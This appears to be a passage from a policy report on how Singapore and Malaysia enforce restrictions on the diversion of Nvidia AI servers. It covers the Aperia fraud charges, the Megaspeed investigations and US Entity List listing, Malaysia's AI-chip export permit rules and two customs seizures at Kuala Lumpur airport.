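2. The statement was false, because someone else was going to have them.
3. They made it fraudulently or dishonestly rather than by mistake.
4. They agreed among themselves to do this, and acted as key officers of the Aperia companies, which makes the companies liable as well.

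Police say Li instead assured Supermicro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies, and that he was one of its employees. If the allegation is true, a leasing business would be good cover, because it explains why a little-known company wants expensive servers that other people will use.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the lie affected the sale, because a person can be guilty under the statute whether or not the false statement was "material" (LawPlayer, *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*). A defendant therefore gains little by arguing that Dell would have sold the servers anyway.

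Prosecutors also do not have to prove that the servers held restricted chips, that they reached China or that anyone broke American law. If Aperia had always meant to sell the servers to a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia, its statement to Dell would have been just as false. Evidence about China could still help the prosecution because it would suggest a motive for lying, and a judge might consider it in sentencing.

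The money-laundering charges cover people who never dealt with a supplier. Police allege that Superphi and NJ Global had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, and that Shi consented to the purchases. A middleman further down the chain can therefore face prison without having made a false statement to anyone. But the charges depend on the underlying fraud, so if the court decides that Aperia did not defraud its suppliers, the case against Shi and the laundering charge over Wei's house will probably both fail.

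### Evidence from the United States and Malaysia

In March 2025 Shanmugam said Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information, because its police had "no visibility beyond our borders". American suppliers would have the orders and correspondence containing the alleged lies, while Malaysia would have the records of what happened to the servers after they arrived.

Prosecutors may find it easier to build a case around Dell than around Supermicro. The April 2026 charge concerns Dell's Singapore branch, so some of the staff and documents are presumably within reach of a local court. In the separate inquiry into the cloud company Megaspeed, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained of Supermicro's limited cooperation.

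The November charges suggest a way for prosecutors to rely less on Malaysia. Superphi and NJ Global are private companies of the type registered in Singapore. If Aperia sold them 917 servers, local invoices and bank records could show that Aperia was not the end user, wherever the machines went next. Aperia's executives could reply that they had meant to keep the servers and changed their minds, but that would be harder to believe of 41 sales in ten months than of one.

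Prosecutors may have focused on false statements to suppliers because false customs declarations would be harder to prove. When a reporter asked Shanmugam in March 2025 who had received the false statements, he mentioned customs documents and said Singapore's own agencies might "have been defrauded". But the fraud charges that police have since described all concern statements to suppliers, and police have announced no charges under the customs laws. A customs declaration that named Malaysia would have correctly stated where the servers went next. To prove it false, prosecutors would need to show that the servers were always meant to go on to another country, and the evidence for that is abroad.

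### Why Nvidia billed so much to Singapore

Nvidia's accounts had drawn attention to Singapore before the police acted, because the company booked 22% of its sales there in the three months to October 2024 but delivered only about 1% there. In that period, Nvidia billed more to Singapore than to any country except the United States. Tan See Leng, the second trade minister, told parliament on February 18, 2025 that most of the delivered chips went to large companies and the government (Heijmans, 2025).

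Tan said the 22% showed where customers received their bills. According to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, he called it common practice for international companies to buy through one hub and have the goods delivered elsewhere. The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry* (2025) reports the same explanation from an Nvidia spokesperson, who said that Nvidia's filings list "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations and that many customers use their Singapore entities to buy products bound for "the US and the West".

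Jamus Lim, an opposition member of parliament, was not satisfied and asked whether this kind of trade served Singapore's foreign policy interests. He pointed out that Nvidia had booked US$91 billion in revenue in the nine months to October 2024, about a fifth of it through Singapore. He did not think the issue was really fraud, and attributed the figures to legitimate accounting. Police carried out the raids eight days later.

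The government's explanation is plausible, and the size of the criminal case supports it. Nvidia's revenue averaged about US$30 billion a quarter over those nine months, so 22% of a quarter's revenue was more than US$6 billion. The alleged fraudulent transactions total US$390 million over more than a year, or around 6% of that amount. Even if every allegation is true, these transactions account for very little of the gap between billing and delivery.

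Tan told parliament that the remaining products billed to Singapore had not physically entered the country, but he did not say where they had gone. His government had no easy way to find out, so diversion can't be ruled out. The billing figures are also a poor guide to the alleged fraud, because they may leave out the servers that Aperia bought from Dell, Supermicro and Asus.

### New guidance for traders

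Singapore has changed its guidance more than its law since the raids. On April 4, 2025, its customs service and trade ministry issued a joint circular, Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025). The circular encourages but does not require companies to check who their customers are, screen end users and look for warning signs such as unusual shipping routes. It also repeats the government's warning about using deception to evade foreign export controls. It does not add AI chips to Singapore's control list.

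On October 14, 2025, Singapore Customs issued a second circular, *Full Declaration of Product Information in Permit Applications* (2025), which told traders to describe their goods clearly, with the brand, model, supplier and ultimate use where these apply. Traders may no longer give only a generic tariff description or a model number.

Requiring traders to name the model could help investigators. A vague description such as "computer equipment" may be accurate but uninformative. Under this rule, a trader must either reveal that the crate holds an AI server or tell a specific lie that prosecutors can use later. But the circular covers only permit applications in Singapore, so it does not affect servers that never pass through the country.

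### How well fraud law works against diversion

Singapore brought serious charges without passing a new law or taking sides on American policy. The charges carry long possible sentences, and Singapore can defend the prosecutions to Beijing as ordinary commercial cases. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the problem was enforcement rather than the law, though he did not rule out changing the law later.

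Fraud law also lets police pursue the profits. If Wei did put S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds into a house, the purchase equaled more than 7% of the US$390 million in transactions that prosecutors first described. A trader with margins like that might ignore a modest fine for a paperwork offense, but would find it much harder to ignore losing the house and spending years in prison.

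The fraud charges still require someone to have lied to the supplier. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the supplier believed the statement, but they do need a supplier that asked about the end user and kept the answer. Dell and Supermicro have reason to ask because, as Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry noted in 2025, the United States expects sellers of advanced chips to check their buyers. Singapore's prosecutions therefore depend in practice on American export controls, even though the charges do not legally rely on them. The charges would also be much harder to bring if the supplier's staff knew the real destination, because it is difficult to prove an intent to deceive people who already know the truth.

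The larger weakness is that enforcement came late. The first alleged lies date from November 2023, but the raids took place in February 2025, and the investigation began only after an anonymous tip-off. The assets that police listed in July 2026 were a house and money in bank accounts, but no servers. The alleged dealings end in the month of the raids, so the police probably stopped this trade, but by then Aperia had allegedly passed on at least 917 machines.

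## The US and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed

Singapore's February 2025 investigation also covered the cloud computing company Megaspeed International, a much larger buyer than Aperia. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore says it learned of their interest only in June 2025. By late November 2026, neither government had announced charges against the company or said publicly where its servers had ended up.

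### What Megaspeed bought and where it put it

Megaspeed rents out computing power and calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, traces it to 7Road International, incorporated in Singapore in 2015. The company took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner.

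Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident, is also known as Alice Huang. She was Megaspeed's director and managing director only from March to November 2023, yet both governments say she was its chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed's only director now on record is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose whereabouts are unclear. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there.

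According to Bloomberg, which Liang cites, Megaspeed imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. This is the best available figure for its purchases, and is nearly twelve times the US$390 million in transactions that Singapore's prosecutors first described in the Aperia case. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Neither government has published a count of servers. At US$300,000 to US$500,000 each, US$4.6 billion would buy roughly 9,000 to 15,000 servers, but some of the money probably went on other equipment.

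Much of this hardware was supposed to be in Malaysia. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which has an office in Johor, imports its own servers and chips and runs them in rented data center space. Megaspeed also has a second Malaysian subsidiary, MSFusion, and a subsidiary in Thailand.

Speedmatrix also had a financial arrangement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The arrangement could have been lawful if Alibaba was only renting computing power, which was allowed at the time. But if Apex was the real buyer of the servers, the sale would have required a license because Apex's parent is Chinese. The same requirement would have applied to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was Chinese. American investigators therefore had reason to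 ask who really owned the servers as well as whether they had left Malaysia.

### Two official accounts

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account of events on November 12, 2026. Four days later, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate public reporting, but they did not specify which reports.

| Date | American account | Singaporean account |
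|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation | Not mentioned |
| February 2025 | Not mentioned | Police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Not mentioned |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Not mentioned |
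| June 24, 2025 (the American account gives only the month) | BIS agents, with Singaporean officers, carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang | BIS carried out a voluntary check with Huang present; police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport |
| After the check | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation | Not mentioned |
| July 7, 2025 | Not mentioned | Police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help with Supermicro |
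| From September 2025 | Not mentioned | Police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI |
| February 2026 | Not mentioned | Police found insufficient evidence against Huang over the declarations, gave her a stern warning on another matter and returned her passport; she left on February 26 |

The visit in June 2025 is the only event that appears in both columns, and the two governments describe even that differently.

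### The check of June 24, 2025

Singapore called the check voluntary, while the American departments called it an "enforcement action". Both descriptions can be true, because Huang could presumably have turned the BIS agents away, at the risk of Megaspeed being put on the Entity List. Each government also had a motive for its wording. Singapore would not want to appear to have enforced American export controls, and the American departments were answering critics who thought they had done too little.

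The accounts also differ on who took part. The American departments said their agents worked "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials". Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs attributed the check to BIS alone and described the police interview as part of Singapore's own investigation. The ministry did not say whether police were present when the BIS agents spoke to Huang.

Neither government has disclosed what the check found. Both accounts place it "at Megaspeed", and neither mentions anyone inspecting servers. If the agents only visited the company in Singapore, they could question Huang and ask for documents, but they would have had to go to the data centers in Malaysia to count the servers.

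The ministry said Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed or Huang through the check. The two governments had therefore been investigating the same company for more than four months without Singapore's police knowing it. Singapore had hardly hidden its own inquiries. Its home affairs minister announced in March 2025 that he had asked the United States for information about servers sent to Malaysia, although that request may not have named Megaspeed.

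BIS may have had a good reason to say nothing about its inquiry, because a leak could have given Megaspeed time to move its servers. But in May it had already asked Nvidia, which had done business with Megaspeed, for sales records, so Nvidia knew of the inquiry before the Singaporean police did.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia cut Megaspeed off before or after the check. If Nvidia acted first, Huang may have had warning that American officials were interested. Bloomberg's figure runs to November 2025, five months after the "no sell" decision, but it is a single total, so it doesn't show whether any hardware arrived in those months.

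### Singapore's requests for help with Supermicro

Singapore's investigators suspected that the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They needed records from abroad to prove this, and especially wanted information about Supermicro.

Such records probably mattered more in the Megaspeed case than in the Aperia case, where the alleged buyers were local. Megaspeed's servers went to affiliates in Malaysia, so the paperwork for any later sale is likely to be there or further along the route.

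According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. Police and prosecutors raised this with the American authorities on July 7, 2025, two weeks after the check, and asked for help getting the company to cooperate. By November 2026 they had received limited information or assistance. The ministry did not explain why it could not get more from Supermicro's Singapore office without American help. The records may have been in the United States.

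The American departments did not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests in their joint statement. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, asked three American agencies about the complaint. The State Department had nothing to add, and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement that it had arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, and two other people. The department accuses them of routing about US$2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Garekar does not name the company. US prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

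That reply may reflect a pending American case. The arrests came within weeks of the end of Singapore's inquiry into Huang, so American prosecutors were presumably building a case against people at Supermicro while Singapore was asking for help with the company. They would have been reluctant to share evidence that might reach the suspects or complicate a trial. The Justice Department has not given this explanation, but it fits the facts better than indifference does.

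### Why Singapore let Alice Huang leave

Police had impounded Huang's passport because she did not live in Singapore and they wanted to be able to question her again. They kept it for eight months. Megaspeed says she left the company during that time, on August 30, 2025 (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

In February 2026 the police, after consulting prosecutors, concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The ministry said it had dealt with other cases similarly.

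The ministry did not directly blame the United States for this result, though readers of its account could easily do so. American help might not have been enough, because Supermicro's files could show what a buyer had told the company but not necessarily where a server went after Malaysia. Huang also may not have been responsible for the declarations, or they may have been accurate.

Her departure looks like a missed opportunity for the Justice Department, which was leading a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed. The company's former chief executive had been in a friendly country without her passport. Neither account mentions an American request to hold or extradite her, though the two governments may have kept one private. If there was no request, Singapore had little reason to keep her once its own case had failed.

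Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. None of the six has been in the country since the investigation began, so the police can seek the company's records there but cannot easily question the people who may have run the company.

### Malaysia's inquiries

Malaysia was best placed to know whether the servers had left the country, but its officials gave several different impressions within a few days. On November 13, 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to the case had been exported from Malaysia, according to The Star's *No indication AI chips were exported from Malaysia in NVIDIA-Megaspeed case* (2026). The same day, his trade ministry, MITI, said it was still working with customs to find out whether any had been.

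The ministry also denied ever clearing Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but MITI said this was routine monitoring of the sector, not an endorsement of the company. It warned companies against misrepresenting their dealings with the government.

Speedmatrix did not have to apply to MITI when it imported its servers, because companies need no permit to bring AI chips into Malaysia. Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country in July 2025. Any servers that left before then would not have needed one, so Malaysian prosecutors would have to look for another offense, such as giving false information to customs.

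Malaysian police had been running their own inquiry since April 2025 into American allegations of chip diversion through Malaysia, including whether local companies had acted as proxies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, declined to say whether police had found evidence. Anwar's statement is therefore best read as meaning that nobody had shown him evidence of exports. On November 19 the trade ministry and customs were still checking, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026).

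Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his country was ready to facilitate any formal request to investigate Speedmatrix (The Star, *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Singapore's account. Singapore's police had asked Malaysia for information by March 2025, and its Ministry of Home Affairs says the police sought information from "destination jurisdictions" in the Megaspeed case. Perhaps those requests were informal or did not concern Speedmatrix. Singapore has publicly complained only about the Americans and has not said what Malaysia provided.

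### The American listing of seven companies

Political pressure on the Commerce Department rose suddenly in early November 2026, after news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

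On November 23 BIS listed seven companies:

- **Under Singapore:** Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions.
- **Under Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International.
- **Under Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand).

BIS justified the decision by citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" diverting advanced computing goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. BIS also did not identify any chips that had reached an unauthorized user. A committee from several departments can make such a listing without first asking for public comment. BIS needed only to find a risk, while Singapore's police did not have enough evidence to act against Huang.

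The resulting license requirement covers everything subject to American export regulations, not only chips. It changed little for Nvidia's sales because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. It matters more for other suppliers and for items such as spare parts. The requirement does not remove the servers Megaspeed already has.

The listing came 17 months after the check, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked why it had taken so long. The Trump administration may have delayed it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies for that reason, although officials had flagged them as security risks. Megaspeed was the first company BIS had added since October 2025. Democratic lawmakers suspect that Nvidia influenced the Commerce investigation and have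 opened an inquiry. The timing makes it likely that politics decided when BIS acted, although the department may also have learned more in the meantime.

### Which companies are Malaysian

MITI disputed the American description within a day. It recognized only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian and had no record of PT Megaspeed International operating or renting space in a Malaysian data center, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites coverage in Thailand. Utusan Malaysia gave the same count in its headline, *Hanya 2 syarikat Malaysia disenarai AS* (2026), which means "Only 2 Malaysian companies listed by US".

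Both sides may be right. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, so Malaysia's company records might well not include PT Megaspeed. But 蕃新聞 found that BIS had listed PT Megaspeed and Speedmatrix at the same address in Johor. BIS may have grouped the companies by address, and MITI by registration. The license requirement applies either way, but the disagreement matters more to investigators, because each government could assume that another country is responsible for the company's records.

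Malaysia still acted on the whole American list. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MITI said its investment agency would advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies. This went much further than MITI's November 13 statement, in which it repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The measure is only advice, so MITI can say that its position has not changed.

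If operators follow the advice, Speedmatrix will have to switch off its servers, move them or sell them. Officials do not yet know how many servers there are, and would then have to track them as they are moved or sold.

### Talks between governments and replies from the companies

Before the listing, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the case with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau during a visit to Washington on November 12 and 13, just as her government published its complaint. Her ministry said they went over "the facts of the case" and agreed to keep talking, according to Garekar. Neither side announced an arrangement for sharing evidence. The State Department's statement on the meeting was about digital priorities and Singapore's coming chairmanship of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group.

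The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that discussions with the American authorities were continuing. He did not object to the decision in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, and said he did not want companies to use Singapore as "a conduit" for getting around American export controls. His tone was warmer than his home affairs ministry's had been twelve days earlier, though he did not promise to change the law.

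Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to take legal action. China has called the spying allegations about Alice Huang "groundless", but it was not responding to the listing. A week before the listing, Megaspeed said its business was lawful and complied with American export controls. It did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the listing.

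Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and check its compliance. The review could produce the first full count of what Megaspeed owns, but the company is paying for it and does not have to publish the result. The count would also prove little until someone compared it with suppliers' sales records in the United States and import records in Malaysia.

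## Malaysia's export permit for AI chips

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send advanced American AI chips out of the country. The rule gave customs officers legal grounds to stop shipments, which they did twice at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. But it applies only to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. Importing the chips requires no license, and in December 2026 the trade minister told parliament that the government did not know who the importers were.

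### How the permit came about

In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, as Fortune (2025) reported. Washington wanted to ensure that servers reached their stated destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules for data centers.

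Malaysia did not yet control AI chips in June, when news reports described a Chinese company using Nvidia servers there to develop AI. The trade ministry, MITI, said it would check whether anyone had broken the law. But it said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune. Investigators later found no evidence of illicit trade.

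Less than four weeks after that statement, MITI announced the permit in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The permit requirement took effect immediately. MITI said it was meant to close gaps while the government considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, which covers goods that need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. The ministry could move quickly because section 12 of the act, a catch-all control, already let it regulate unlisted goods.

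### Which chips count

The technical definitions are in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8, or 4,800.

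The rule covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some weaker chips, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered if its density is at least 3.2. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers, so the rule doesn't cover weaker gaming cards.

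The rule also covers computers, including servers, that contain a covered chip. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the chip definitions mirror the US classification 3A090. MITI's announcement mentioned only chips of US origin, but the directive has no such limit, so a powerful enough Chinese chip would also be covered.

### Who must notify the ministry

Exporters, intermediaries and freight forwarders must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before they export covered chips or move them through Malaysia, but under the directive this duty applies only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". Restricted activities are work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and transactions with people engaged in such work.

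The rule is much narrower than MITI's announcement, which said that "all" exports and transits of the chips needed a permit. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons link does not have to notify anyone. Baker McKenzie also thought it unclear how closely MITI would police sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI uses. A trader sending servers to a Chinese chatbot company could argue that the rule does not apply.

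MITI appears to prefer the broader reading. In its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, it tells exporters to submit an assessment form whenever their product meets the technical definition, or when they can't tell whether it does. The instructions do not mention suspicion. But the offense is a breach of section 12(1), so a court would have to apply the wording of that section rather than the guideline. Prosecutors could sometimes avoid this problem by showing that the buyer also works on weapons, since dealing with such a buyer is itself a restricted activity, though much of the evidence they would need about the buyer would probably be in China.

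Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would solve this, because listed goods need a permit whatever the exporter suspects. Malaysia had not done so a year later. In July 2026 it notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the measure as export licensing for "unlisted strategic goods", according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). The notification cites UN Security Council Resolution 1540, so Malaysia can present the permit as part of a UN obligation rather than as enforcement of American policy. That resolution concerns weapons of mass destruction, so it supports the directive's narrow wording better than the ministry's claim that the permit covers every export. The Malaysian law firm DNH mentions amendments to the act proposed for 2026, which could offer another fix.

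A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved for someone who breaks the rule unknowingly, so a careless freight forwarder could still go to prison for five years.

### One server leaving Malaysia

Suppose the server with eight B300 chips from the earlier example has reached a data center in Malaysia, and its owner now wants to sell it abroad. If the owner follows MITI's guideline, the sale goes as follows:

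1. The owner compares the chips with the directive's thresholds. A B300 is far above them, so the server is covered.
2. At least 30 days before departure, the owner emails the assessment form to the secretariat. It must give the chip model and quantity, the name and address of the end user, the intended use, the route and the final destination. The owner must also state whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions.
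3. The secretariat replies by email, saying whether the owner needs a permit.
4. If so, the owner applies for one, attaching the manufacturer's product classification and a re-export license from the country the chips came from.
5. The server can leave once the ministry has issued the permit.

An application that truthfully named China as the server's destination would probably fail at the fourth step, because BIS would be unlikely to license the shipment. Malaysia does not claim to enforce American controls, but because it asks for the American license, BIS's decision affects Malaysia's permit process.

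A dishonest owner could name a false buyer in another country. The secretariat could then ask for documents about the buyer or contact that country's government. But the form has no space for serial numbers, so officials could not use it to match the departing server to the one the manufacturer sold, or to check later that the same server had reached the named buyer.

The owner could also skip the form and describe the server as something else. MITI would then not know about the sale, and only a customs inspection could stop it. The permit rule also applies in free trade zones, which closes one loophole.

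### Chips that enter and stay

Under Malaysian law, the government gets little information about chips before they are shipped onward. Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that importers need no license and data centers do not have to disclose who uses their computers. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, but officials have no register of users to check this against.

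The lack of import controls reflects the purpose of the Strategic Trade Act. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) sets out that purpose in its opening words, which do not mention imports. Lawmakers were worried about weapons parts leaving the country and had no particular reason to track computers that stayed there. To require import permits for chips, MITI would probably have to amend the act or use another law.

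The directive also does not cover sales within Malaysia. One Malaysian company can sell a server to another without either company notifying the secretariat, even though American rules can require a license for the transfer. An investigator may then find that the importer no longer has the server and can point to a lawful local sale.

Nvidia knows more about some of these data centers than the Malaysian government does. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. But these are private conditions, and they do not give Malaysian officials access to the customer information.

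The government can therefore punish an undeclared departure without knowing which chips are in the country. An inspector who finds an empty rack in a data center has no import permit to show whether a server was ever there. In its guideline, MITI tells exporters to be suspicious of an unusually large number of chips for a data center with no clear purpose, but the ministry has no routine way to spot this warning sign itself.

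### The two airport seizures

Both seizures took place in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The details below are from The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The values per server are simple averages.

| | First seizure | Second seizure |
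|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | June 5, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
| Date of announcement | June 26, 2026 | October 28, 2026 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Total value | RM52.9 million (about US$13 million) | About RM50 million (US$12.2 million) |
| Average value per server | About US$180,000 | About US$407,000 |
| False description | "Computer components" | Electric components |
| Planned destination | Another country in Asia | Another country in Asia |

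Zulkifli Muhammad, the airport's customs director in June, said the shippers had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions. He said re-exporting the servers would have required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, but declined to give more details while the investigation continued. In October his successor, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said that the second shipment had come from an Asian country and that the shippers had no permit to send it on. She would not say where the chips originated or where they were going.

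Neither official publicly named China as the destination, though it is the likely one because US controls are the main reason to smuggle such servers across Asia. In both cases, a Malaysian company had helped with the shipment, and customs called it in to assist the investigation. Neither announcement mentioned charges against anyone.

The seizures show that the permit can stop servers before they reach the buyer, which Singapore's fraud cases have not done. They also show that customs was willing to act on MITI's broad reading of the rule, since neither director mentioned a weapons link. A defense lawyer could still raise the point in court. Prosecutors might prefer to rely on the false description of the goods, which would be easier to prove than what the shipper suspected about the end user.

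Both shipments had been flown in from abroad and were due to leave again, so they don't show whether servers are disappearing from Malaysian data centers. Customs also seized only 102 servers, while Megaspeed alone probably bought thousands. Both directors said only that officers found the servers through inspections, so it is unclear whether the officers had a tip-off or could find similar shipments without one.

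Aspalila linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. If she is right, losing RM52.9 million of servers did not deter the group. The highest fine for a company is RM20 million, less than half the value of either shipment, so confiscation may be the larger penalty. Prison should be a stronger deterrent, but only if investigators can find the organizers and bring them to court in Malaysia.

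### The review of past re-exports

The Megaspeed scandal led Malaysia to look at shipments it had missed. On November 10, 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, who had succeeded Zafrul as trade minister, said Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix was not under investigation. According to Teoh, he said there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said it was checking past re-exports with customs.

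On November 14 the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, gave more details of the police inquiry into chip diversion. The Straits Times reports that police were investigating under the Strategic Trade Act with customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. MITI led the work. Johari's earlier remark is puzzling in light of this, though the inquiry may not have covered Speedmatrix. Including the central bank and the tax authority is promising, because investigators could use payments to identify a buyer not named on any customs form.

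Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin then told parliament on November 19 that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law, covering both chips brought into the country and chips that had passed through it (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

Lawful exports will probably be easier to count in the review than illegal ones, because exporters who followed the rule after July 2025 submitted an assessment form to MITI. A smuggler may have left only a customs entry for "computer components", which looks like thousands of others.

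Investigators could instead start with the servers that arrived. They could take suppliers' sales records, visit the data centers that were supposed to receive the servers, and look for any that were missing. They would need to know who had bought the servers.

### Malaysia's request for the importers' names

On December 1, Johari said the United States should give Malaysia a list of the companies and data center operators importing Nvidia chips, according to The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026). He asked parliament how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the government would use the list to track shipments in a public registry.

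Malaysia arguably needs outside help. Nvidia's chips often arrive inside another manufacturer's servers, sometimes through a trader in a third country, and the importer may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. American investigators can get suppliers' records that Malaysia cannot easily demand, as they did when they asked Nvidia for its sales to Megaspeed. In October 2025 a Republican senator urged the Trump administration to help Malaysia stop chip smuggling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025).

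Malaysia arguably had plenty of time to collect this information itself. The United States had asked it to monitor Nvidia shipments more than 20 months earlier, and Zafrul had set up a task force. MITI and the digital ministry jointly oversee data centers through a Data Centre Task Force, according to the Malaysian news site The Vibes. In November Johari said MITI would notify 117 approved data center projects of the new American requirements once Washington had officially communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The ministry could have asked the same operators how many AI servers they had, who owned them and who had supplied them.

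A voluntary survey would have given officials a starting point, though some operators might have refused or lied, and it would have missed traders who never put their servers in a data center. The government could also have proposed an import notification when it introduced the export permit. It may have held back to avoid discouraging investors, especially those with Chinese customers.

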